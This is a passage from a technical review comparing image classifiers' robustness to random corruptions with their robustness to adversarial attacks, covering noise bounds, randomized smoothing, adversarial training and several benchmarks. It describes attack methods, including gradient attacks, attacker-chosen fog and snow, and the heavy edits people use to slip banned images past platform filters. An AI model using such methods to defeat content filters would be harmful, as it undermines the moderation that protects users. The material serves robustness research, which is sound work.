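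In any single direction fixed in advance, however, a noisy copy has typically moved only about 0.1. The total distance is large because small moves in thousands of perpendicular directions add up. If the nearest errors begin 0.5 away in one particular direction, noise of length 5.54 will usually miss them because so little of it points that way, but an attacker can reach them by moving the image 0.5 in that direction alone.

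### The formula for a flat boundary

For a linear model, the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, and the noise error rate fixes the distance to the nearest error exactly. Let $D$ be the distance from the clean image to the boundary and $u$ the direction that leads straight to it. A noisy copy is wrong if the noise $\varepsilon$ has moved it at least $D$ in that direction. The part of the noise along $u$ is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many dimensions there are, so the error rate is

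$$\mu=\mathbb{P}(u\cdot\varepsilon\ge D)=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{D}{\sigma}\right).$$

Here $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. Solving for $D$ gives the formula of Ford and colleagues:

$$D=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

In their example, a linear model misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of an image when the noise has $\sigma=0.1$. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33, the nearest error is $2.33\sigma$, or about 0.23, from the original image. In three dimensions, a typical noisy copy would be 0.17 from the original, closer than the nearest error. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 from the original, more than 20 times as far as the nearest error.

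The distance also grows slowly as the error rate falls. The table shows the formula's results at $\sigma=0.1$ and the number of failures to expect in 50,000 noisy images.

| Error rate under noise | Distance to nearest error | Expected failures in 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 5,000 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 500 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 50 |
| 0.01% | 0.37 | 5 |
| 0.00003% | 0.50 | 0.014 |

Cutting the error rate a thousandfold, from 10% to 0.01%, makes the nearest error less than three times as far away. The last row shows how a noise test can miss a weakness entirely. Suppose every one of 50,000 test images is 0.5 away from a flat error boundary. Each noisy copy then has about a 3 in 10 million chance of failing, and a test with one copy per image has about a 98.6% chance of recording no failures. Yet an attacker who can change each image by slightly more than 0.5 could fool the model on every one.

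Stronger noise makes such a test more sensitive. At $\sigma=0.38$, the highest noise severity in ImageNet-C, a flat boundary at a distance of 0.5 would cause about 9% errors (ignoring the clipping of extreme values). But even a linear model with 1% errors at that severity would have its boundary only 0.88 away. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 150,528 colour values, so a move of 0.88 spread evenly over them changes each by about 0.6 of a brightness step.

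Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, had already proved a similar relation for nonlinear classifiers whose boundaries curve only slightly. Random noise must be roughly $\sqrt{n}$ times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation before it changes the label, where $n$ is the number of dimensions. For color images of 224 by 224 pixels, this factor is nearly 400. This is consistent with the linear formula, in which noise of length $\sqrt{n}\,D$ has $\sigma=D$ and crosses the boundary 16% of the time.

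Fawzi and Moosavi-Dezfooli's analysis also covers an attacker who can combine only $m$ randomly chosen directions out of $d$. The shortest perturbation that changes the network's answer is then about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as an unrestricted attacker's. With 1% of the directions, it is only 10 times as long. Fawzi and colleagues tested this prediction on four combinations of network and dataset, with 1,000 images each. Even with 1% of the directions, the average measured length was within 10% of the prediction. In a demonstration, they built a perturbation from faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", which changed the network's answer to "pineapple" although the picture looked the same. So even a limited search finds perturbations far more likely to change the network's answer than random ones of the same length.

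### What errors in noise imply

Real networks are not linear. For them, Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that holds for error sets of any shape. Take Gaussian noise around one image, let $\mu$ be the error rate under that noise, and let $\epsilon^*$ be the median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest error. If $\mu$ is below one half, then

$$\epsilon^*\le-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

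The two sides are equal when the error set is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. Of all error sets that contain 1% of the noisy copies, a half-space has the largest median distance from the noisy copies to the nearest error. For any model with a 1% error rate at $\sigma=0.1$, at least half of all noisy copies must therefore lie within 0.23 of an error.

The theorem concerns the distance from noisy copies to the nearest error, and it doesn't determine the distance from the clean image. For example, suppose a model's errors fill a half-space that contains 1% of the noisy copies, except that the model is correct at every point within 5 of the clean image. The error rate under noise is still 1%, because nearly all noisy copies lie about 5.54 from the clean image, but the nearest error is now 5 away instead of 0.23. Ford and colleagues conclude that models will not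 be secure against attack until they are perfect on average-case corruptions. The theorem supports this for attacks that start from noisy images, but for attacks on clean images the conclusion also requires the decision boundary to be roughly flat.

### What the absence of errors leaves open

The inequality sets a maximum distance from the clean image to the nearest error. A lower error rate raises that maximum but doesn't guarantee any minimum distance. A nonlinear model can have a thin region of errors that reaches almost to the clean image but has so little volume that random noise almost never lands in it.

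The region need not even be thin. Suppose a model is wrong at every point at a distance between 0.05 and 5 from a clean CIFAR-10 image and right everywhere else. Noise with $\sigma=0.1$ almost never produces a copy closer than 5, so the model would get a perfect score on a noise test. Adding more noise levels would test more distances but still leave gaps between them.

A larger sample doesn't solve this problem. If 50,000 noisy copies of one image produce no errors, a standard calculation gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.006%. With $\sigma=0.1$, that bound would put the nearest error at least 0.38 from the image if the model were linear, but it gives no minimum distance for a network whose decision boundary is unknown.

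*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) introduced a better way to estimate very small error rates. The method scores how close each noisy copy of an image comes to causing an error, keeps the closest ones, makes random variations of them, and repeats. Multiplying together the shares that pass each stage gives an estimate of the overall error rate. If one copy in ten passes each of seven stages, the estimate is one in ten million. Because the result is a statistical estimate, finding no errors does not prove that none exist. Even an exact error rate would not measure how far the nearest error is from the original image.

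Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, found this kind of hidden weakness in a network trained to classify points in 500 dimensions as lying on a sphere of radius 1 or on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million random test points. But an attack that moved points only along their own sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

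They also trained a simpler network whose boundary is always an ellipsoid, which let them check mathematically whether it had any errors. When trained on 50 million points, it had none. When trained on one million, it made no errors on 20 million random test points, but 325 of the 500 numbers that determine its boundary were outside the correct range, so it had errors that random testing missed. The test points came from the task itself and were not noisy copies of one image, but the same limit applies to any test based on random samples.

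### How closely trained networks follow the formula

These examples show what is possible, but the networks that Ford and colleagues tested were mostly less extreme. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network made errors 1% of the time. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly adjusts the image in the direction that most increases the network's error, while keeping the total change within a limit. For a linear model, the distance to the nearest error would be 2.33 times the noise level.

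The tests covered CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, including ordinary ones, ones trained with Gaussian noise, and a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples. Most results were close to the linear prediction. The network trained on adversarial examples deviated most, and its errors were further away than predicted. These results are good evidence that noise errors and small adversarial perturbations were related in these networks, but weaker evidence about the exact distance to the nearest error, because an attack can miss a closer one.

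An ImageNet network classified 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda picture as "miniature poodle" at $\sigma=0.08$. From that rate, Ford and colleagues' formula predicted a poodle error at a distance of 0.246 from the original picture, and an attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong class found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. If the boundary at 0.024 were flat, about 38% of noisy copies would fall on the wrong side of it. So either the network misclassifies noisy copies of this picture far more often than the poodle errors alone suggest, or the boundary near the picture is far from flat.

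Ford and colleagues also tested the inequality directly by attacking 1,000 noisy copies of each image. For all five networks, the median distance to an error was already close to the maximum that the theorem allows, so it could increase much only if the error rate under noise fell. They calculate that under noise as strong as $\sigma=0.6$, a linear model's error rate would have to be below $10^{-15}$ for its nearest error to be at a distance of more than 5.

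One network, trained on adversarial examples of handwritten digits, did not fit this pattern. It resisted small attacks but did worse than an ordinary network under noise. It appears to turn grey pixels black or white, which removes small changes but makes the decision boundary far from flat.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer another explanation for why errors lie so close. They adjusted many images of random noise until a network assigned each one to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence, then measured how many dimensions the resulting images spread across. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under attack, the generated images for one class spread across about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. Salvatore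 and colleagues infer that each class region nearly fills the space, so every image lies close to every other class.

The comparison of 18 networks partly supports this, because networks with lower-dimensional class regions were more robust. But a region can spread across many dimensions without filling them, just as the surface of a ball extends in all three dimensions but has no volume. The samples also began as random noise, which already spreads across every dimension, and this may explain part of the result. A class region could therefore come close to an image without containing many of its noisy copies, as the noise results require.

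### Randomized smoothing

Noise can support a proof of robustness if it is part of the classifier. In randomized smoothing, a network classifies many noisy copies of an image, and the most common answer becomes the final one. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved how far an attacker can alter the image without changing the final answer.

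Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the probability that the network gives the winning answer on a noisy copy, and $p_B$ an upper bound on the probability of any other answer. No change with an $\ell_2$ length below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the vote. $R$ is called the certified radius. The simplest choice for $p_B$ is $1-p_A$, which reduces the formula to $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. If a network answers "dog" on 99% of noisy copies with $\sigma=0.25$, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58. If it answers "dog" on 90%, the radius is 0.32.

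The proof asks which network would be easiest to attack, given only that it answers "dog" with probability $p_A$. When an attacker moves the image by $\delta$, all the noisy copies move with it. The network that loses the most "dog" votes turns out to be one with a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. Its share of "dog" votes falls to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

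which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2$ is less than $R$. In the example with 99% agreement, a change of length 0.4 leaves "dog" with at least 77% of the votes. Every other network with the same initial share does at least as well.

This is the linear formula again, with $\mu=1-p_A$. It gives the exact distance to an error for a single linear model, and a guaranteed minimum distance for a vote over any network's predictions on noisy copies of the input. A thin spike of errors can cause the network itself to fail, but it hardly affects the vote because few noisy copies land in it.

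Cohen and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet with a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images. They certified 500 test images. The table shows the share of these images that the vote classified correctly with at least the stated certified radius.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

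These guarantees hold, apart from a chance of at most 0.1% per image that sampling error produces a false certificate. But the radii are small. A change of length 1.0 could alter ten pixels by 80 brightness steps or a thousand by 8. An attacker who changes every colour value in a 224-by-224 image by one brightness step can produce a change of length 1.5, three times the smallest radius in the table.

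The guarantee also covers only changes limited by $\ell_2$ length. Cohen and colleagues proved that no larger region can be certified from the vote probabilities alone. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later extensions that use different forms of noise to certify regions of other shapes.

### Why a noise score is not a certificate

A good score on a benchmark's noise images suggests that a network might work well inside a smoothed classifier. It doesn't certify the network, because the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier's vote over noisy copies of an image. The benchmark also has too few noisy copies to certify a vote. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image to estimate $p_A$, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. The stored ImageNet-C files contain one Gaussian-noise copy of each image at each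 severity. At Cohen and colleagues' confidence level, nine copies would be too few to certify any radius, even if the network classified them all the same way.

Average accuracy under noise doesn't show how often the network is right on each image. An accuracy of 90% could mean that the network is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every image, or that it is always right on nine images out of ten and always wrong on the tenth. The certified radii would be very different in these two cases, but a test with one noisy copy per image would give the same score.

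### Blur, fog and contrast

*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extends the comparison between random and worst-case changes to other kinds of noise, including noise concentrated in a few pixels and Gaussian noise that is correlated between pixels. For correlated noise, $\sqrt{d}$ is replaced by a factor that depends on how much the noise varies in the direction of the nearest boundary. Like the mathematics above, these results apply only when the random change is added to the image and the boundary is approximately flat.

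Most of the other corruptions in ImageNet-C work differently from random noise. Lowering the contrast, for example, moves every colour value towards the image's average by the same proportion. If a CIFAR-10 image's values have a standard deviation of 0.25, halving its contrast moves it by 6.9, which is further than typical noise with $\sigma=0.1$, but always to the same point. Since this gives no distribution of samples around the image, an error rate for that image and a distance derived from it have no meaning.

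A fixed blur turns each image into one particular blurred image. Simulated fog is partly random, but the foggy copies of an image don't surround it the way copies with Gaussian noise do. High accuracy on these corruptions therefore gives no certified radius within which the model's prediction can't change, and we can't use the isoperimetric inequality to convert error rates on them into distances to the nearest error. We need experiments to find out whether training against one kind of change helps with another.

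## What experiments show about robustness to corruptions and to attacks

Researchers usually test whether the two kinds of robustness rise together by training a network to resist one kind of change and then measuring it on the other. Training against attacks has often raised the average score on simulated corruptions, mostly by improving results on noise and some kinds of blur. It has also lowered accuracy on both photographs and handwritten digits with simulated fog. The evidence that robustness to corruptions improves robustness to attacks is weaker, and several models with good corruption scores had very little resistance to attack.

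### Adversarial training and noise training

Adversarial training is the standard defence against adversarial perturbations. At each step, an attack looks for the change that most increases the network's error within a size limit, and the network then learns from the altered image and its correct label. If $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable values and $L$ for the penalty on a wrong answer, training looks for

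$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

Noise training replaces the maximum with an average over random noise.

Ford and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10-C, a version of ImageNet-C made from CIFAR-10's small photographs. They tested one network trained on ordinary images, one trained against attacks, and two trained on images with added Gaussian noise. The noise's standard deviation was drawn at random, up to 0.1 for one network and 0.4 for the other. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

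| Training | Average of 15 types | Mildest contrast | Severest contrast | Severest fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3 | 94.7 | 85.7 | 76.6 |
| Adversarial | 80.9 | 86.7 | 55.3 | 44.2 |
| Noise up to 0.1 | 81.2 | 90.5 | 19.4 | 38.0 |
| Noise up to 0.4 | 74.7 | 76.5 | 18.0 | 24.0 |

Adversarial training and weak noise training each raised the average by more than four points. Noise training also made the network moderately more resistant to attack, though less than adversarial training did. This supports a link between robustness to corruptions and robustness to attacks, at least for noise.

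However, the average includes large losses on some corruption types. The adversarially trained network did better than the ordinary one on eight of the 15 types and worse on seven. It gained between 15 and 30 points on glass blur and on each of the three noises, but lost about 1.5 points averaged over the other eleven types. Laugros and colleagues later found that the noises in such benchmarks overlap strongly. Counting the three as one would reduce the overall gain from 4.7 points to 2.4.

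Ford and colleagues do not explain the losses on contrast and fog. One plausible reason is that both corruptions shrink the differences between neighbouring pixels. Adversarial training and noise training teach a network to ignore small differences, but these may be all that remains of the object in a foggy or low-contrast image.

For ImageNet, Ford and colleagues had no suitable adversarially trained network, so they tested only noise training. It raised an Inception v3 network's average accuracy from 45.0% to 52.6% when their program added the corruptions just before the test. On the stored ImageNet-C files, which also contain JPEG compression, the gain was smaller, from 38.8% to 42.7%. Under Gaussian noise at the highest severity, the noise-trained network correctly classified 57% of images with freshly added noise but only 10% of the stored versions, although people can hardly see the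 difference. Robustness to noise may therefore depend on the exact form of the noise, even without an attacker.

### The strength of the training attack

Several earlier studies had concluded that adversarial training does not improve corruption robustness or even harms it. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions*, point out that these studies used published networks without adjusting the size of the attack used in training. They trained their own ResNet-18 networks with a range of limits on attack size.

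Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose from 74.5% for an ordinary network to 82.7% for one trained against changes of at most one brightness step out of 255 in each colour value. With the customary limit of eight steps, accuracy was 73.8%, slightly below the ordinary network's. Training against larger changes lowers accuracy on clean images, and at some point this loss outweighs the benefit under corruption. Kireev and colleagues conclude that the network most robust to attack is not necessarily a good choice for corrupted images.

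The table shows the best results, in per cent, from their search over limits. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and the $\ell_\infty$ limit applies to the largest change in any colour value.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 47.5 |
| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ limit | 93.3 | 82.7 | 86.5 | 47.7 |
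| Adversarial, $\ell_2$ limit | 93.6 | 83.4 | 86.3 | 48.4 |

This is a strong result on CIFAR-10 for such a general method. The best gain on the larger photographs of ImageNet-100 is 0.9 points, which is too small to be much evidence of a link between robustness to corruptions and robustness to attacks.

The result at eight steps also seems to conflict with that of Ford and colleagues, whose adversarially trained network gained over four points. Kireev and colleagues attribute the difference to network design and training settings. The two averages also cover slightly different corruptions, because Ford and colleagues used speckle noise and Gaussian blur instead of the standard list's Gaussian noise and frost. Whether strong adversarial training helps or hurts the average thus depends on details that a summary would normally leave out.

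Kireev and colleagues also compared adversarial training with noise training, which reached 80.5% on CIFAR-10-C at its best setting. A network trained only on noisy images with $\sigma=0.05$ had its lowest error penalty at almost exactly that noise level, and a higher penalty under both stronger and weaker noise. Nearly all the training images were about the same distance from their originals, so the network wasn't trained to perform well at shorter distances. Adding noise to only half of the training images largely fixed this.

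Adversarial training with an $\ell_2$ limit improved average accuracy on all four groups of corruptions (noise, blur, weather and digital). Noise training greatly improved accuracy on noise but lowered it on the weather and digital groups. On fog and contrast individually, every method in the comparison did worse than ordinary training, as Ford and colleagues had found.

### Noise as a check on defences

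A defence can appear to work because it disables the attack used to test it. Most attacks use the gradient, which measures how each small change to the image would alter the network's error. If a defence makes the gradient vanish, the attack fails to find errors that still exist. A test with random noise does not use gradients, so a vanishing gradient cannot distort its results.

Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already shown to fail in this way. The defences included JPEG compression, reducing the number of colours, removing noise, and randomly resizing the image. None of them improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. Ford and colleagues argue that a noise test would have shown early that these defences fail, and that researchers should distrust any defence that improves results only against small attacks.

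The test is a sensible quick warning sign, but it can wrongly approve or wrongly reject a defence. Adversarial logit pairing trains a network to give similar scores to an image and its attacked copy. Attackers could get around this defence, but it still made models steadier under ordinary corruptions. Kireev and colleagues note that the improvement was on Tiny ImageNet-P, a benchmark that measures how steady a model's predictions stay as an image changes slightly from frame to frame. A developer who relied on that benchmark would have approved the defence.

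The test can also reject a network that does resist small attacks. It would have rejected the digit classifier that Ford and colleagues found to be an exception to their geometric account, which resisted small attacks but did worse under noise. Under Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.3$, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. When each pixel had a 20% chance of turning black, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary network. The classifier resisted small changes through a trick that made other changes more harmful.

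### Handwritten digits

The same trick appears in a larger comparison. Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, applied 15 corruptions to MNIST, a set of small black-and-white images of handwritten digits. They chose the corruptions from 31 candidates to cause varied failures while leaving the digits readable. They tested an ordinary network, three adversarially trained ones, and two unusual designs that other researchers had proposed as more robust. The averages in the last column include the clean test images.

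| Model | Impulse noise | Brightness | Fog | Edges only | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 95.2% | 97.3% | 91.7% | 67.2% | 91.2% |
| Adversarially trained, first | 57.5% | 44.6% | 65.2% | 79.8% | 80.1% |
| Adversarially trained, second | 55.7% | 10.4% | 50.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Adversarially trained, third | 50.3% | 31.0% | 62.3% | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| Capsule network | 85.5% | 19.7% | 16.3% | 78.5% | 77.6% |
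| Generative model (ABS) | 97.1% | 98.1% | 52.1% | 62.8% | 82.5% |

All five alternatives had lower average accuracy than the ordinary network. The adversarially trained networks made between 2.1 and 2.4 times as many errors as the ordinary network. One of them classified 10.4% of brightened digits correctly, about what random guessing among ten digits would achieve.

Mu and Gilmer point to earlier researchers' finding that one of these networks rounds grey pixels to black or white. Rounding protects against small attacks because nearly all MNIST pixels are already black or white. But if brightening lifts the black background past mid-grey, rounding turns the whole picture white. Rounding also cannot repair impulse noise, which replaces pixels with values that are already black or white.

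Most of the damage came from a few corruption types. For the first adversarially trained network in the table, impulse noise, brightness, fog and an inverted stripe account for about four-fifths of the lost accuracy. But all three adversarially trained networks beat the ordinary one by more than 12 points on images reduced to their edges. The networks also differed in design, so adversarial training may not explain the whole gap.

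MNIST is an unusually simple dataset, and the trick would not work on colour photographs, which have many intermediate pixel values. Mu and Gilmer contrast their result with CIFAR-10-C, where adversarial training improves performance. Their experiment is still a clear counterexample to the idea that resistance to small attacks carries over to ordinary image damage.

### Squeezing a network

Another way to test the link is to change something other than the network's training images and see whether both kinds of robustness change. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) does this with a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10.

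Stevinson and colleagues studied a possible cause of adversarial vulnerability. A network may need to represent more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share directions. Strengthening one feature then slightly strengthens or weakens others, and an attacker can exploit this interference. To control how much sharing was necessary, they put a narrow layer of two to ten dimensions just before the network's final decision among ten classes.

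To test whether a narrower layer makes the network worse at everything, they measured accuracy on clean images, on CIFAR-10-C, and under an attack that could change each colour value by at most two brightness steps out of 255. Each figure is an average over five networks.

| Dimensions in the narrow layer | Clean | Corrupted | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
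| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |

Corruption accuracy fell by 27 points as the layer narrowed, while accuracy under attack fell by only 2.3 points. Under corruption, the networks kept between 85% and 87% of their clean accuracy. In this experiment, the corruption score therefore mostly reflected how good the classifier was in general and was almost useless for predicting the outcome of an attack. Widening the layer from two dimensions to ten would greatly improve a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, but an attacker could still defeat the network on most images.

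Stevinson and colleagues also conclude that vulnerability to attack comes from a specific geometric mechanism and not from a general lack of capacity. The table supports this conclusion less well. Accuracy under attack was low from the start, so it had little room to fall, and its small decline follows the same order as the other two columns. Accuracy was also only 13.8% with the widest layer, where interference between the classes was weakest, so something else must contribute to the vulnerability. They accept that interference is sufficient to cause vulnerability but not necessary.

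None of these four settings resisted attacks well. The experiment therefore shows that corruption accuracy can change a lot without a matching change in adversarial robustness, but it can't show how corruption accuracy changes when adversarial robustness improves.

### Fog and snow chosen by an attacker

Comparisons between ImageNet-C and the usual attacks vary both the kind of image change and how it is chosen. ImageNet-C uses visible damage such as fog, chosen without regard to the model, whereas the usual attacks use tiny pixel changes chosen to defeat a particular model. Other combinations are possible, such as fog chosen to defeat a particular model.

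| Type of change | Chosen without the tested model | Chosen to defeat the tested model |
|---|---|---|
| Small pixel changes | Random noise | Standard attacks |
| Simulated weather | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-UA |
| Heavy editing | Image obfuscation benchmark | Possible, but outside that benchmark |

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, which tests models against attacks that their developers did not prepare for. The original version has six attacks, including fog, snow, warping and changes to JPEG-compressed data. In each, the attacker adjusts the details of the change to suit the model. A later version of the paper describes nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new.

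In examples from Kang and colleagues, random fog and snow hardly affect the classifier, but fog and snow chosen by an attacker cause confident mistakes, even though the attacker's snowflakes are fainter than the random ones. Heavy random snow can therefore be a weaker test than light snow placed by an attacker, and a severity level on a corruption benchmark does not indicate how much harm that type of weather could do.

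Their score compares a model with others that had the benefit of training against the attack in question. For attack $A$ at six strengths $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_6$, the Unforeseen Attack Robustness of model $M$ is

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Acc}$ is the model's accuracy under attack, and $\mathrm{ATA}$ is the best accuracy a reference network reached after adversarial training against the same attack. If a model averages 20% over the six strengths and the reference networks average 80%, the model's score is 25.

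Kang and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-100 with different $\ell_\infty$ limits. For each network, the table compares the score against the kind of attack used in training with the average score against the six unforeseen attacks.

| Training limit, in brightness steps | Clean accuracy | Score, familiar attack | Score, unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
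| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Both scores rise as the limit increases to four steps. Beyond that, the network keeps improving against the familiar attack for a while but gets worse against the unforeseen ones. Kireev and colleagues' corruption results also peak at a small limit and then decline. In both cases, heavy training against one kind of change produced a network that resisted mainly that change.

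Training with an $\ell_2$ limit worked better and scored 50.7 against unforeseen attacks. It substantially improved results against all of them except fog designed by an attacker. Fog was also an exception on CIFAR-10-C, where adversarial training had reduced accuracy on randomly generated fog.

ImageNet-UA also provides evidence on whether training methods that improve robustness to corruptions help against attacks. AugMix, a training method that does well on ImageNet-C, raised a ResNet-50's average unforeseen score from 13.2 to 23.2. The score rose from 15.8 to 28.6 for the fog attack and from 11.9 to 24.7 for the snow attack. Against attacks with an $\ell_\infty$ limit, it rose only from 2.7 to 6.1. Against the JPEG attack it stayed at 1.8, although JPEG compression is one of the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

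Corruption training can thus give some protection against an attacker who uses similar-looking changes. The protection is small, since a score of 28.6 means the network kept less than a third of the accuracy that a specially trained one would have kept. *Position* (2024), a paper on building resilience to new attacks, notes that researchers still have little theory to predict which attacks a given defence will generalise to. It also notes that the ImageNet evaluation uses only eight of the proposed attacks, at three strengths, to limit the computation needed.

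### Edited images that hide their content

People who want to get a banned picture past an online platform's filter can change it visibly, as long as other people still recognise it. *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark for this situation with 22 kinds of heavy editing, based on manipulations that Google had seen people use against its filters.

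The edits do not depend on the model being tested, so every model receives the same images, as with ImageNet-C. But Stimberg and colleagues looked for settings that did the most damage to one large reference network while leaving at least 48 of 50 sample images recognisable to a person. The benchmark therefore contains changes designed to fool a classifier, though not necessarily the one being tested.

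They reserved three of the 22 edits for testing and let developers train on the other 19. A model gets credit for an image only if it answers correctly under all three reserved edits. Before weighting the object classes equally, the score is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\min_{c\in\{c_1,c_2,c_3\}}\mathbf{1}\{f(c(x))=y\}\Big].$$

This imitates a person who tries three edits and keeps whichever one fools the model. It combines a fixed list of edits, as in a corruption benchmark, with a worst case for each image, as in adversarial robustness. The worst-case score can be much lower than the average. A model with 80% accuracy on each edit averages 80%, but its worst-case score could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, depending on how often the edits cause it to fail on the same images. If its failures were independent across edits, the score would be about 51%.

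Adversarial training with a limit of four brightness steps reduced accuracy on the reserved edits. Stimberg and colleagues contrast this with Kireev and colleagues' results and suggest that their own edits change the image too drastically for resistance to small changes to help. Training on the 19 permitted edits did not protect against small pixel attacks, but it improved results on all eight other ImageNet test sets they tried, most of all on ImageNet-C, whose corruptions are the most similar to the edits.

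AugMix again helped with only some changes. It gave a large improvement on images overlaid with faint triangles but none on an edit that combined a change of perspective with another photograph. Larger models and larger training sets helped more broadly. Results across the two benchmarks suggest that robustness depends heavily on how similar the training changes are to the test changes, whether or not an attacker chooses the test changes. An attacker's ability to choose them adds a separate difficulty.

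### Vision-language models

Most of this evidence comes from classifiers that choose from a fixed list of labels. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and answer in words. The models come from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families, and all have openly available weights. The largest has 30 billion parameters, so the results do not cover the biggest commercial systems.

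The benchmark has 49 types of change, of which 42 come in three severities and seven are either on or off, giving 133 settings. Saxena and colleagues applied each setting to the images in 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, a test of visual understanding, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which requires more specialist reasoning. They also ran every question without its image to see how much a model could answer from the text alone.

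The main comparison covers nine models, which answered 85% to 91% of MMBench questions correctly with clean images. The most harmful setting lowered each model's accuracy by 26 to 34 points, to between 53% and 62%. Without any image the models scored 38% to 45%, so even the worst setting left them some useful visual information.

The visible severity of a change was a poor predictor of how much it lowered the models' scores. Mild glass blur lowered scores by an average of 8.1 points, while a severe reduction in brightness lowered them by 1.6. Resampling and warping the image caused the largest drops, and turning it upside down lowered scores more than 39 of the 42 graded changes did at their highest severity. The models often performed well despite heavy noise and compression.

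The losses on MMMU-Pro were smaller, between 6 and 15 points at worst, but they don't indicate greater robustness, because the images raised accuracy by only 7 to 17 points to begin with. For the smallest Qwen model, the worst setting lowered accuracy by 7.4 points and the image had raised it by 7.1, so the model would have done about as well without the image.

Saxena and colleagues leave out attackers who adapt their changes to the model. Their "worst-case drop" is the largest drop caused by applying any one of the 133 settings to every image. An attacker could choose a different setting for each image, or a change that is not on the list. The benchmark therefore gives an upper limit, but no lower limit, on accuracy against an attacker who can use all 133 settings. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the upper limit is 60%, which is its accuracy under the worst single setting.

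A smaller experiment by Stevinson and colleagues shows how wide the gap can be in a related model. They used a CLIP model, which learns to match images with text and is similar to the image-processing component in many vision-language models. They selected 10,000 ImageNet pictures that the model classified correctly before an attack and incorrectly after it. The attack changed each colour value by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about five brightness steps. When they added random noise to the original pictures instead, the model still classified 98% correctly.

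This shows that a small attack can defeat a model on a picture where it withstands random noise. It doesn't show how often such attacks succeed, because the sample contains only successful ones. It also doesn't measure the models in VLM-RobustBench, which answer questions and may process images differently. A direct comparison for vision-language models would require running attacks with a stated limit on the same models and questions as the 133 settings.

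## What changes when the camera or its settings change

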